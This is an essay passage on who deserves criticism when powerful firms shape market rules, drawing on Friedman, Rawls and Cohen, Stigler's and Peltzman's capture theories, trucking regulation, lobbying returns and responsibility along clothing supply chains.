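# Rule-Makers or Participants: Who Should Be Criticised When Powerful Companies Shape the Rules of Technology Markets

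## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

"Don't hate the player, hate the game" is an American saying that the rapper Ice-T built a song on in 1999. It means that people who dislike how a competition turns out should object to its rules, not to those who do well under them. Ice-T was answering envious rivals, but people now use the saying more widely to defend conduct that is legal, profitable and unpopular, such as a company's booking its profits in a tax haven. The defence has some merit, because a company that turns down a tax break its rivals take puts itself at a disadvantage without changing the law. But people wrote that law, and they may have done so at the company's request.

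The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic version of the defence for business. He wrote in 1962 that "there is one and only one social responsibility of business", which is to increase its profits while staying within the rules of the game. These rules are the laws, contracts, standards and platform terms that decide what participants may do and what it earns them. In a Chicago Booth podcast episode, *What Is the Alternative to Friedman’s Capitalism?*, the economist Luigi Zingales explains Friedman's division of labour, in which government sets the rules and companies, as players, pursue profit. *Corporations were never supposed to write the rules of the game* (Kline, 2023) contrasts Friedman's sentence with some sixty years of lobbying, which is the attempt to influence officials' decisions through contact, information or argument. The division of labour breaks down if companies help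 to write the rules.

### Rule-makers, rule-shapers and ordinary participants

People in three different roles can be criticised for an unfair result. A rule-maker has the authority to set or change the rules, as legislatures, regulators, stock exchanges and the owners of online platforms do. A rule-shaper acts under the rules but has enough money, expertise or access to influence them. An ordinary participant, such as a driver, a buyer, a small developer or an employee, acts under the rules and cannot change them alone. One company can hold several of these roles. A platform owner sets terms for the sellers on its platform, lobbies the legislature that regulates platforms, and obeys many laws it had no part in making.

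The saying fits an ordinary participant such as a driver, who can truthfully answer that the rules came from elsewhere. A legislature cannot say that. A company that helps shape the rules is the hard case, because each answer is partly true. Officials signed the law, but the company's defence ("we only follow the rules") depends on the rules having come from somebody else, and the company helped shape them.

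Martin Wolf, an economics commentator who once agreed with Friedman, pressed this objection in a 2020 essay for ProMarket, an online magazine from the University of Chicago. Wolf argued that companies play "according to rules they largely set themselves", as lobbyists, donors and funders of research. He relied on the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why small groups whose members each have a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have little. A rule might cost ten million buyers a dollar each and give two producers five million dollars apiece. Each producer then has good reason to hire a lobbyist, but a buyer loses too little to make even writing a letter worthwhile. The economist George Stigler based his theory of regulatory capture on a similar imbalance. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its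 own.

Wolf's "largely" is too strong as a general claim, because companies lobby against one another and lose some fights. His evidence is a list of successes (lobbying for thin bank capital, ever longer copyright, and tax systems that shelter profits), which cannot show how often lobbying fails. His remedy also contains a tension. He writes that companies have a social obligation to use their power "to create a good game", but a few paragraphs later he says society must prevent them from writing the rules at all. He would ban corporate political contributions and allow lobbying only in the open. Kline takes up only the idea of a social obligation, arguing that companies already shape the rules and so should help improve them. They disagree over whether anyone can trust a company to improve rules that affect its profits.

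### Choosing the rules and choosing a move

The saying rests on a distinction between choosing rules and choosing moves within them, which the economist James M. Buchanan spent much of his career working out. Brennan and Buchanan (2018), in *The Reason of Rules*, first published in 1985, start from the fact that people pursue their own interests and that those interests collide. In their view, people could either become morally better, a project with what they call a dubious record of success, or stay as they are, "moral warts and all", and live under rules that turn self-interest to common advantage. Adam Smith had shown that a market can do this, as when a baker feeds the town while trying only to earn a living. The baker does not need to understand the system or be unusually virtuous, but the town does need decent laws and someone to enforce them.

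On this view, criticising the players is mostly useless, and it is better to change the rules. But Brennan and Buchanan are also wary of trusting rule-makers. They complain that economists carefully catalogued the failures of markets and then left the repairs to governments of "moral superpersons", although legislators have interests too. This makes it harder to explain how good rules come about, and part of the answer is timing. *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a 2023 Econlib essay on the book, argues that people who choose rules for the long run can agree more easily because they do not know where they will end up under them. Four card players have little reason to quarrel over whether aces count high or low before the deal, but afterwards each will favour the rule that suits their own hand.

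A company that lobbies over a bill already knows its costs, its market share and which clause would hurt a rival more than itself, so it lacks the uncertainty that makes agreement on fair rules plausible. This explains what is suspicious about rule-shapers better than the complaint that they are greedy, since the baker may be just as greedy. It also shows the limit of Brennan and Buchanan's optimism about reform. They ask how reform can get past "identifiable self-interest", but offer little more than a declared faith that scholars and citizens can improve the rules they live by.

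### Rawls, Cohen and the player within fair rules

If the rules were fair, would everyone who obeyed them be beyond criticism? The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), came close to answering yes, at least as far as justice is concerned. He applied his principles of justice to the basic structure of society, by which he meant the constitution, the legal and economic systems and, more contentiously, the family. One of those principles, the difference principle, permits inequalities of income and wealth only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst off. It applies to the tax code but not to an engineer's decision to ask for a raise. As Hodgson (2012) sums up the position in *Why the Basic Structure?*, people meet the demands of justice by obeying the rules of the basic structure and doing what it takes to sustain it.

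Rawls started there because the basic structure profoundly affects people's lives from birth. Hodgson compares it to a game already under way when a child is born, which the child cannot refuse to join and whose rules affect most of life. Nobody could justify imposing an ordinary game on someone in this way, so the rules have to meet a very demanding standard. Once they do, people are free to pursue their own plans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives a similar account, in which society secures fairness in the background and individuals then choose freely within a fair set of rules.

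Rawls's view offers companies that shape the rules a weaker defence than it may seem to, because it covers only participants under fair rules and gives them a duty to help sustain those rules. A company that lobbies to tilt a fair rule in its own favour breaks that duty, and a company that profits from a rule it has already tilted cannot appeal to Rawls at all.

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, thought that Rawls asked too little of people, even when they act under fair rules. Cohen's *Where the Action Is* (1997) makes this argument about people with scarce talents. A surgeon, for example, might treat forty patients a week at her present pay but only twenty if higher taxes cut it, although she could treat forty at the lower pay without hardship. A legislature that cares about the poor will keep her taxes low, because the poor would lose more from the missing operations than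 they would gain from the revenue. The law has then done all it can for the worst off, and the result seems to satisfy Rawls's principle that inequalities must benefit them. Cohen objected that the inequality is necessary only because the surgeon would choose to work less for lower pay. On Rawls's own account, citizens of a just society accept the principles of justice and act on them. A surgeon who sincerely accepted Rawls's principle would not demand more pay than she needs to do the work.

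Rawlsians answer that the principle applies to institutions and not to surgeons. Cohen replied with a dilemma about what counts as an institution. If the basic structure includes only the laws the state enforces, Rawls has drawn the line arbitrarily, since he chose the basic structure for its profound effects and unenforced customs have profound effects too. When both spouses have jobs but the family expects the wife to do most of the housework, that expectation shapes her life even though no law requires it. If the basic structure includes such customs, it also includes personal choices, because a custom exists only as long as people keep following it.

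Cohen also gave an example from business. In 1988 top executives earned 6.5 times the wage of a production worker in West Germany and 17.5 times in the United States. He attributed the gap to ethos, the shared attitudes behind people's normal conduct, and concluded that the German ethos had left the lowest paid better off. The figures alone don't establish this. West German law gave employees seats on the boards of large companies, and unions there bargained for whole industries, so a Rawlsian can attribute at least part of the difference to institutions.

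The dilemma is the stronger argument, though Cohen was careful about how far it goes. It shows that justice can apply to personal choices. By itself, it does not rule out comparing a person in a market to a game player who tries to score as many points as possible but does not play unjustly, because they obey the rules. To defeat that comparison, Cohen needed his other argument, about what sincere acceptance of the principles requires. Someone who never accepted the difference principle can dismiss that argument.

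Hodgson defends Rawls by changing the reason for caring about the basic structure. On his account, the size of an arrangement's effect on income matters less than whether it has controlling influence over a person's ability to form and pursue a plan of life. Legal rules have that influence and a sexist ethos can, but the surgeon's habit of holding out for more money does not, at least where the institutions around her already satisfy the difference principle. Cohen also faces a practical difficulty, raised by a contributor to Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (late entrant)* (2009). Under Rawls, a bricklayer who can choose his hours works until the extra pay no longer makes up for the extra effort and time away from his family, and society adjusts taxes and benefits around such choices. Under Cohen's ethos, he apparently owes extra hours to people worse off than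 himself, but he has no good way to find out where he stands relative to them or how many hours would be enough.

The bricklayer's excuse is ignorance, but a large company is much less ignorant, since one that employs lobbyists and economists can usually work out whom a rule will hurt. Hodgson's test also applies to some companies. He allows that a multinational's impact on the world's poorest people can be a primary concern of justice while its impact on French citizens is not, because the poorest are so much more vulnerable to it. He also concedes that where institutions are unjust enough, even a money-seeking ethos may come to control the lives of those at the bottom. Both men's arguments therefore put more weight on the choices of the powerful under bad rules than on anyone's choices under good ones.

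### Causing a harm, deserving blame, owing payment, having to help

Cohen thought an ethos could have deeply unjust effects without the people who follow it being equally unjust or all deserving blame. He warned against saying that individuals merely take part in an accepted practice, since only their choices keep it going. He also warned against treating each of them as a villain, since habit is strong and breaking it can require great sacrifice. This position makes sense only if there are several kinds of responsibility.

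Consider a paper mill that discharges bleach into a river within the limits of its permit, and suppose that the fish downstream die.

- The mill **caused** the harm.
- Its managers are **to blame** only if they knew or should have known what the bleach would do, and had some reasonable alternative.
- The mill may **owe compensation** even if they are blameless, since many legal systems impose liability without fault for some kinds of damage.
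- The townspeople, who discharged nothing, may have **a duty to help change** the permit, simply because they are able to.

Backward-looking responsibility is blame or liability for a harm already done. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to help change an arrangement, whether or not one is at fault for it. In a variant of the case, the managers had test results showing that the bleach was killing fish, kept them private, and lobbied the regulator for a loose permit. They still broke no rule, but they are to blame for the permit itself, so having complied with it is no defence.

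The philosopher Marion Smiley distinguishes backward-looking blame from forward-looking responsibility in Philosophy Talk's *Are We All to Blame?* (2020), a radio discussion. Josh Landy, one of the hosts, grew up in England in a family of Ukrainian Jews, and asked whether he was responsible for British imperialism. Smiley could not see how he was to blame, because blame requires a causal contribution, but she thought he might be responsible for helping to get rid of what remains of it. She also put responsibility on a sliding scale, so that more can fairly be asked of tenured academics with free time than of people who work eighteen hours a day and cannot risk their jobs. She said that a citizen who voted against a war still bears some responsibility, partly because of the benefits the state provides. This fits her distinction less neatly, because receiving a benefit does not cause anything,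 and so makes better sense as a reason for a forward-looking duty than as a ground for blame.

Structural injustice is systematic disadvantage that many people produce by acting within accepted rules, without any one wrongdoer. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that participants share a responsibility for changing such outcomes. Her example is Sandy, a single mother whose building is about to become condominiums and who can find almost nothing else she can afford. Young concluded that the owner, the landlord and the broker need not have done anything wrong. *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?* (Estlund, 2020) calls this the culprit problem: "How can something be wrong without any culprits?" Estlund points out that it matters to Sandy whether she has suffered a wrong or a misfortune, since resentment makes sense towards a wrong but not towards a hurricane.

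Estlund thinks Young stopped looking for culprits too soon. Her list leaves out officials, voters and people who did not bother to vote. He leaves open whether there can be injustice with no culprit, but his advice is useful for any market. When every player looks innocent, we should examine whoever made the rule, and then whoever asked for it.

### A race between two firms

In a simple game theory model, two equal firms each decide whether to hold back or to race, where racing might mean launching a product before testing it properly. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

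If the other firm holds back, a firm gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Promises to hold back do not help, because a firm that breaks its promise while the other keeps it still gets 4. In general, a race is a situation in which each competitor gains by speeding up whatever the others do, though all or most would be better off if everyone held back.

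Now suppose a regulator imposes a 2-point fine on any firm that races. If its rival holds back, a firm gets 2 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets −1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Holding back is better whatever the rival does, so both firms hold back and neither is fined. Any fine above 1 point would have the same effect. Each firm ends up 2 points better off than before, so each should want the fine, including the firm that had been racing hardest.

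Now suppose one firm is stronger, perhaps because it starts with more customers, so that when both race, the stronger firm gets 3.5 and the weaker firm gets 0.5. Everything else stays the same.

| Stronger firm, weaker firm | Equal firms | Equal firms, fine of 2 | Unequal firms | Unequal firms, fine of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Stronger races alone | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
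| Weaker races alone | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 3.5, 0.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |

(In the two columns for equal firms, "stronger" and "weaker" are only labels.)

Without a fine, each firm still does better by racing. With the fine, the weaker firm does better by holding back, whatever the stronger firm does. The stronger firm can see this, and it gets 3 if it also holds back and 2 if it races. So the fine again leads both firms to hold back, and each gets 3. But the stronger firm got 3.5 without the fine, so it would give up as much as half a point to keep the fine from becoming law.

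The two races look the same from outside, and in both, each firm can truthfully say that it would lose heavily by stopping alone. That is a fair excuse for racing, but not for blocking the fine. A firm in the equal race would be better off if all the firms stopped, so it has good reason to support a rule that makes them stop, while the stronger firm in the unequal race profits from the race continuing.

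The weaker firm, though, stands to gain 2.5 points from the fine, five times what the stronger firm stands to lose. If influence followed the stakes, the fine would pass. The stronger firm wins only if it also has better access, more money or officials who already listen to it, so a motive for blocking a rule does not show that a firm blocked it. The two firms could also bargain. If the fine passed and the weaker firm paid the stronger firm 1, they would get 4 and 2, and both would be better off than without the fine. Real firms can seldom do this openly, because competition law tends to treat paying a rival to compete less as collusion.

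The numbers leave out the effects on everyone except the two firms, and the possibility of collusion shows why those effects matter. If racing means skipping safety tests, the public has its own reasons to want a fine on racing. If racing means cutting prices, customers benefit from it, and the fine protects a cartel. A firm that asks for regulation may therefore be trying to escape a harmful race or to limit competition at its customers' expense.

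Opposition to a rule is just as easy to misread. If the fine in the example with equal firms applies to only one of them, perhaps because the other is based abroad, the firm facing the fine holds back, its rival races, and the payoffs are 0 and 4. A trapped firm that would welcome a fine on everyone loses a point under this one, so it has an honest reason to oppose it. To distinguish this firm from one that profits from the race, one has to find out whether it would accept the same fine if its rivals faced it too.

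## Truck weight limits in the 1930s: how the theory of regulatory capture began

In the early 1930s every US state limited how heavy a truck could be, and the limits varied widely. A four-wheel truck could weigh up to 33,600 pounds in New York but only 18,000 in Kentucky. Heavy trucks damage roads, so a state with poor roads had good reason to set a low limit. The railways also wanted low limits. Before 1925 trucks had worked almost entirely inside cities, but by 1930 they carried about 4 percent of intercity freight and were beating the railways on short trips and small loads.

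Stigler, who taught at the University of Chicago, used these limits to test a general claim about regulation. Most economists assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public from monopoly and other market failures. Stigler had begun to doubt this by 1962, when he and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in states with and without utility regulation. According to Chicago Booth, they used data from the early 1920s and allowed for differences in income, urbanisation, fuel prices and hydropower. They found no evidence that regulation made electricity cheaper, which raised the question of why it existed. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) answered that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

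### What Stigler measured

Stigler expected three groups to influence a state's weight limit. Farmers owned nearly a million trucks and would want to use heavy ones. Railways would want low limits, especially where they carried freight short distances, because trucks competed best on short hauls. The public would want to protect the roads, so states with better roads could allow heavier trucks.

He tested this with a regression, a method that estimates how much one quantity changes with each of several others while the rest stay fixed. He ran it on states' weight limits, once for four-wheel trucks and once for six-wheel trucks. Each extra mile in a state's average railway haul, for example, was associated with a four-wheel truck limit 28.7 pounds higher. Multiplying each estimate by the gap between the lowest and highest states on that factor shows how much the factor mattered.

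| What differs between states | Lowest and highest state | Rise in limit, four-wheel trucks | Rise in limit, six-wheel trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks on farms per 1,000 agricultural workers | Kentucky 20, New Jersey 230 | 7,100 lb | 9,200 lb |
| Average railway haul | Vermont 110 miles, Wyoming 287 miles | 5,100 lb | 13,900 lb |
| Share of roads with a high-quality surface | North Dakota 0.01%, New Jersey 23.3% | 6,200 lb | 5,900 lb |

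All the effects run in the direction Stigler expected. For four-wheel trucks, though, the railway factor has the smallest effect of the three, and road quality, which represents the public's interest, matters somewhat more. Together, the three factors account for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler wrote that all three were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce estimates so far from zero, but his road estimate for six-wheel trucks is too uncertain to pass the usual test.

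His best evidence came from two states that he could not fit neatly into the regression. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more. A truck does the same damage to a road whether or not it stops at a second station, but a truck running between two stations competes with the train.

Stigler's other test concerned occupational licensing, which lets an occupation keep out newcomers because practising without a licence is a crime. For eleven occupations, including barbers, lawyers and embalmers, he recorded the year each state first licensed them. He predicted that licensing would come earlier where an occupation made up more of the workforce, and so had more votes, and where more of its members lived in big cities, which makes organising easier. Only nine of his 22 estimates were significant, though all nine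 had the expected sign. When he pooled the occupations, living in cities still mattered but the occupation's size did not.

Stigler admitted that his results on occupational licensing were "not robust" and blamed crude data. For instance, he used 1930 figures for each state's barbers, although 14 states were licensing barbers by 1910. He also found that licensed professions had higher incomes than unlicensed ones in 1960, but licensing may have caused the difference. He simply assumed that the licensed professions had earned more beforehand. The most telling result concerned vets, whose main customers, livestock farmers, were unusually easy to organise. States with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later.

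### Why small groups win

Stigler's explanation starts from the state's power to coerce people through taxes and bans, which no private company has. An industry that can direct this power can earn more than it could by competing. It might ask for cash, barriers against new rivals, legally enforced prices, or rules that hold back a substitute product, such as the truck limits or the rules butter producers wanted against margarine.

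Industries often prefer such rules to cash because cash attracts newcomers who want a share. Stigler's example was the federal quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He estimated that refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to split it with every new refinery.

Voters put up with this partly because they cannot vote on one rule at a time. They choose a representative every few years on many issues at once, and studying any single rule takes more effort than the savings are worth. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies and gains little support from voters who would each save a few dollars. Industries can also give a party the votes and resources that Stigler said it needs.

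Large groups find it harder to offer these things, partly because each member has little at stake and partly because members can rely on others to contribute, a point Stigler took from Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a limit on trucks is worth $20 million to the railways, costs truckers $20 million, and takes a $1 million campaign to win or to defeat. If there are two railways, each stands to gain $10 million, so either would pay for the whole campaign alone. If there are a thousand trucking firms, each stands to lose $20,000, and none will spend $1 million to save that. They could pay $1,000 each, but every firm does best if the others pay, since it benefits from the victory anyway. Olson called this free riding. He thought large groups overcome it mainly by compelling members to pay, as some unions do, or by giving paying members something extra, such as cheap insurance.

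Farmers do not fit this account well. They were numerous and scattered, yet Stigler's estimates suggest that they won higher weight limits for trucks. He suggested that in very large industries such as farming, the political party does the organising itself. That is plausible, but it means that a group can win without being small, and it does not explain how far a regulator will go to please the losing side.

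### Peltzman's regulator

Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, took up that question in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), which dropped the idea that regulation goes entirely to the highest bidder. In his model, the regulator sets a price *p* to maximise political support, M(*p*, π), where π is the industry's profit. Support falls when the price rises, because customers object, and it rises with profit, because the industry rewards regulators who help it. Profit depends on the price, so π = f(*p*).

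A small rise in price changes support in two ways. It loses M_p directly, where M_p is the (negative) effect of price on support. It also adds f′(*p*) to profit, and each unit of profit is worth M_π in support. At the best price the two effects cancel:

M_p + M_π f′(*p*) = 0, so f′(*p*) = −M_p / M_π.

The right-hand side is positive as long as customers object at all to a higher price. So f′(*p*) must also be positive, which means that a higher price would still raise profit. The regulator therefore sets the price below the monopoly price, where profit peaks and f′(*p*) is zero.

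Suppose customers buy 10 − *p* units and each unit costs 2 to make. Profit is then f(*p*) = (*p* − 2)(10 − *p*), and f′(*p*) = 12 − 2*p*. Competition would push the price down to 2, and a monopolist would charge 6. Let support be M = π − *p*²/2, so that M_p = −*p* and M_π = 1. The condition becomes 12 − 2*p* = *p*, which gives a price of 4.

| Price | Industry profit | Political support |
|---|---|---|
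| 2 (competition) | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 4 (regulator's choice) | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 6 (monopoly) | 16 | −2 |

Cutting the price from 6 to 5 reduces the industry's profit by only 1 and pleases customers greatly, while cutting it from 3 to 2 eliminates a profit of 7 to please customers who were already paying little. The politically best price lies between these extremes, so the industry gets much of what it wants but not everything.

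Peltzman used the model to explain why governments had regulated two different kinds of industry. In the example, the regulator gains 6 points of support by regulating a market at either extreme, but only 1.5 by regulating one where the price is already 5. It was therefore attractive to regulate both railways and electric utilities, which had little competition, and trucking and taxis, which had a lot.

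The example also shows that capture is harder to recognise than Stigler's article implied. A regulated price of 4 harms customers if the price under competition would have been 2, but helps them if a monopolist would have charged 6. The industry earns a profit of 12 under regulation in both cases. Anyone who calls the result capture therefore has to say what would have happened without the industry's influence.

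### What it takes to prove capture

Stigler's main result was that states with long rail hauls allowed heavier trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point to an explanation other than regulatory capture, which they take from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. In a thinly populated state, goods travel further by rail and a heavy truck endangers fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about safety would also allow heavier trucks where hauls were long. Stigler's regressions left out population density, so they cannot separate the two explanations. Licensing has a similar alternative explanation, since states may have licensed occupations first where customers most needed protection.

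Carrigan and Coglianese also think Stigler overstated how much control business has, at least in his much-quoted "as a rule" sentence. In his defence, they add that he wrote elsewhere in the article that large industries do not always get their way. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, is harsher. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), a collection of essays on the theory, he calls the sentence "a kind of fairy tale". One of his counterexamples is the 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars, which carmakers fought and officials expected to cost over $600 million a year. Sunstein's list includes rules he worked on, so it is no more a random sample than Stigler's, but a few clear exceptions are enough to refute "as a rule".

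In the collection, Carpenter himself objects to Stigler's method. In 1975 Stigler wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects", which implies that a rule was presumably made for whoever gains from it. Carpenter shows why this fails. Even an unbiased drug regulator will know more about old companies than new ones, because it has seen more of their products. It may therefore trust the old companies more and approve their drugs faster, giving them an advantage that nobody intended.

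Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose a stricter standard. Someone who alleges capture should:

- state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

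In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated railways. He predicted that the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that one interested observer expected capture, though writers have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened.

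By this standard, Stigler's regressions do not establish capture in the country as a whole, because they neither identify a limit that would have served the public nor show what the railways did to change it. The rules in Texas and Louisiana come much closer to establishing it. If a weight limit is meant to protect roads and drivers, halving it when a truck serves a second station does not fit that purpose. According to a Cato Institute history of trucking regulation, pressure and lawsuits from railways were the main forces behind state regulation of trucks and buses between 1914 and 1931. California began to regulate them only after the railways sued its commission. However, Stigler inferred the railways' part in the station rule from its wording, so it remains to be shown who proposed it.

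Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that laws passed by Congress could stand in for the public interest, so that capture would mean departing from a law's purpose. This test works when an agency weakens a law, but not when the industry shaped the law from the start.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under weak capture, an industry reduces the benefits of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new one. A truck limit that railways pushed down by a ton may still protect roads better than no limit, so the sensible reform is to raise it. Stigler's followers often concluded from evidence of capture that the government should stop regulating, but that follows only if the capture is strong.

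### How the truckers lost in 1980

Trucking later became a strong case for ending regulation, but by then regulation protected the truckers, who had opposed federal regulation until the mid-1930s. In 1935 Congress gave the ICC power over trucking between states. Existing firms could claim licences, while newcomers had to apply. As a result, according to Stigler's figures, the number of licensed interstate carriers fell from about 20,800 in 1945 to 16,000 in 1967, although the freight they carried grew enormously and newcomers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year.

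Peltzman saw the next stage himself and describes it in the collection. In 1970 and 1971 he worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and sat on a committee that wanted more competition within and between trucking and rail. The truckers and the Teamsters, the union of their drivers, lobbied hard against it. The railways and the companies that shipped goods stood to gain but hardly lobbied. The plan failed after Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, called a meeting at the White House and explained that most members had a few truckers and a Teamsters branch in their district and were frightened of the vote.

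This is a very clear account of industry influence, with a witness, a motive and a stated reason for the decision. But it does not quite meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because they require a shift in policy and the truckers prevented one. Their test will tend to miss an industry that keeps an old rule in place, even when that rule does as much harm as a new one. They accept that requiring proof of intent may make them miss some cases, but think false accusations are the more common error.

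Four years later Ford was president, and he told his advisers to make deregulating transport their highest priority. By 1980 Congress had enacted every item on the committee's 1971 agenda, including the Motor Carrier Act, which made it much easier to enter trucking and cut prices. The truckers' lobby had largely collapsed, freight prices fell and the railways recovered. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House regulatory review office, writes in Lancieri and colleagues' collection that deregulating several industries, including trucking and airlines, brought benefits worth tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly to consumers.

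This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which organised producers get the rules they want. Crandall's *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation* observed in 1986 that neither Stigler's theory nor Peltzman's necessarily predicts when deregulation will succeed. Peltzman's explanation is that the old arrangement had become too expensive. Inflation was rising, so falling prices in a major industry had great political value. The Penn Central railway had gone bankrupt, the government had taken it over, and Congress was covering losses that reached several billion dollars. In his model, angrier customers lead the regulator to choose a lower price, but nothing makes it give up control of prices altogether. Peltzman now accepts that capture theory explains how industries influence existing regulation much better than it explains why regulation begins or ends.

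### What lobbying earns

Stigler treated regulation as something an industry buys. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) uses data on all federal energy legislation and all lobbying by energy companies during the Congress of 2007 and 2008 to estimate a model in which companies on both sides of each proposal decide how much to spend. It estimates that a group spending $3 million with no rival lobbying would change a policy's chance of becoming law by only 1.2 percentage points. Rival lobbies also cancelled about a fifth of one another's effects.

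Lobbying still returned 137 to 152 percent on average because the policies were worth so much. Kang put the average value of a policy to one group at over $500 million, and 1.2 percent of that is $6 million, twice the cost of the campaign. So a company can have a strong reason to lobby even though its lobbying rarely decides the outcome, and its spending is poor evidence that it caused a law to pass.

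The combined effect of lobbying can be larger on a single bill with high stakes. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions but never became law. The researchers estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 percent, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. In the 1971 contest over trucking, truckers similarly defended what they had while the railways and shippers stayed quiet.

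Electric utilities, where Stigler's doubts began, provide the most striking ratio. In *Power Play*, Van Orden studied what happened when utilities became freer to give to political campaigns. They gave only $45,000 a year more, but their regulators then allowed them about $4 million a year more in returns, or nearly $90 for every extra dollar donated. If donations alone bought that increase, utilities would have every reason to give far more. Donations probably work alongside other things the figure leaves out, such as personal access and hired lobbyists.

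Investors also seem to believe that lobbying pays. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* examines share prices around the passage of a 2007 law that restricted lobbying in Congress. Shares in companies that lobby fell by 0.7 percent over three days and 1.4 percent over 21 days, relative to what market movements would predict. These figures measure the losses investors expected, and investors may have been wrong.

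### Blaming people who respond to incentives

Stigler ended his article by mocking economists who denounced the ICC for favouring the railways. He thought this made as much sense as criticising the Great Atlantic and Pacific Tea Company, a grocery chain, for selling groceries. He argued that preaching to the commissioners would achieve nothing, and that reformers should change the political support behind the commission and ensure that commissioners were no longer rewarded for their services to the industry.

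This is mostly right as advice about what works, but it does not show that nobody did anything wrong. An accountant who steals also responds to incentives, and an auditor can explain the theft by the lack of checks without thinking the accountant innocent. The comparison with a grocer also overlooks that commissioners and legislators hold power that belongs to the public, whereas a grocer sells its own goods to customers who choose to buy them. When officials use that power to favour an industry, the people who pay have not agreed to the deal.

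Stigler's contrast between preaching and changing incentives is also too sharp, because criticism can change incentives. He himself wrote that politics would filter out fewer weakly held preferences if citizens could get information more easily. In Peltzman's example, if customers objected twice as strongly to high prices, so that support became M = π − *p*², the regulator would choose a price of 3 instead of 4, and the industry's profit would fall from 12 to 7. A journalist can have this effect by explaining to customers what a rule costs them, without persuading any commissioner to behave better.

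Ford's case is a good test of how far an incentive can excuse someone. Peltzman describes him as the "same man" in "different times", and another Republican leader in 1971 would probably have given the same warning. Replacing Ford would therefore be a poor strategy for reform, but he is still responsible for what he did, because he could have let the bill go to a vote and chose to protect his members from it.

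Under the theory, the people with the least at stake have the best excuse for not acting. A shopper who pays a few dollars more for freight each year without knowing why is not to blame for failing to organise. The large companies that shipped goods in 1971 had much more to gain and could have lobbied. They did not cause the old rules merely by staying quiet, but they were better placed than shoppers to help change them, so they had more of what the philosophers call forward-looking responsibility.

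Anat Admati, a finance professor at Stanford, extends that duty to experts. She argues in the collection that "unconflicted experts" in particular should help write and enforce rules, because the public cannot follow the details and the industry pays its own experts to do so. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, she tried this herself by writing a book with Martin Hellwig for general readers about how weakly governments regulated banks. She says the book won praise but had limited influence on policy. An expert who does this work carries the burden alone while everyone shares any benefit, which is Olson's free-rider problem again. Universities and foundations that want such experts to speak up therefore have a reason to pay for their time.

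## Clothing factories and data-labelling offices: responsibility shared along a supply chain

Nobody in particular set the terms on which the world makes its clothes, whereas state legislatures set the truck weight limits and the railways had an obvious motive to press for low ones. Iris Marion Young, the philosopher of structural injustice, used the clothing trade to ask who is responsible for a harm with so many contributors. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes typical conditions in the factories that activists call sweatshops. Shifts run from 10 to 16 hours in the busy season, some workers are 13 or 14, fire exits are often blocked, and wages are often far below the legal minimum. Workers who try to form a union risk dismissal, beatings or worse.

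To show how far removed shoppers are from all this, Young used an example from the economists Kimberly Elliott and Richard Freeman, who traced clothes on sale at J.C. Penney, an American department store, back to the Philippines. The store bought from an American importer, which passed the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a local contractor, who divided the work among many small factories, which also sent pieces out for people to sew at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

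Everyone in the supply chain has an excuse. Shoppers blame the factory owner for mistreating the workers, and retailers say they don't own the factory and aren't legally responsible for it. The factory owner says that rivals pay the same wages, that the exporter wants the order cheap and on time, and that the business is barely solvent. The government says it needs the jobs and that enforcing its labour laws would send the orders to another poor country. Some governments, often on the advice of international economic experts, set up export zones where factories are exempt from the usual taxes and regulations.

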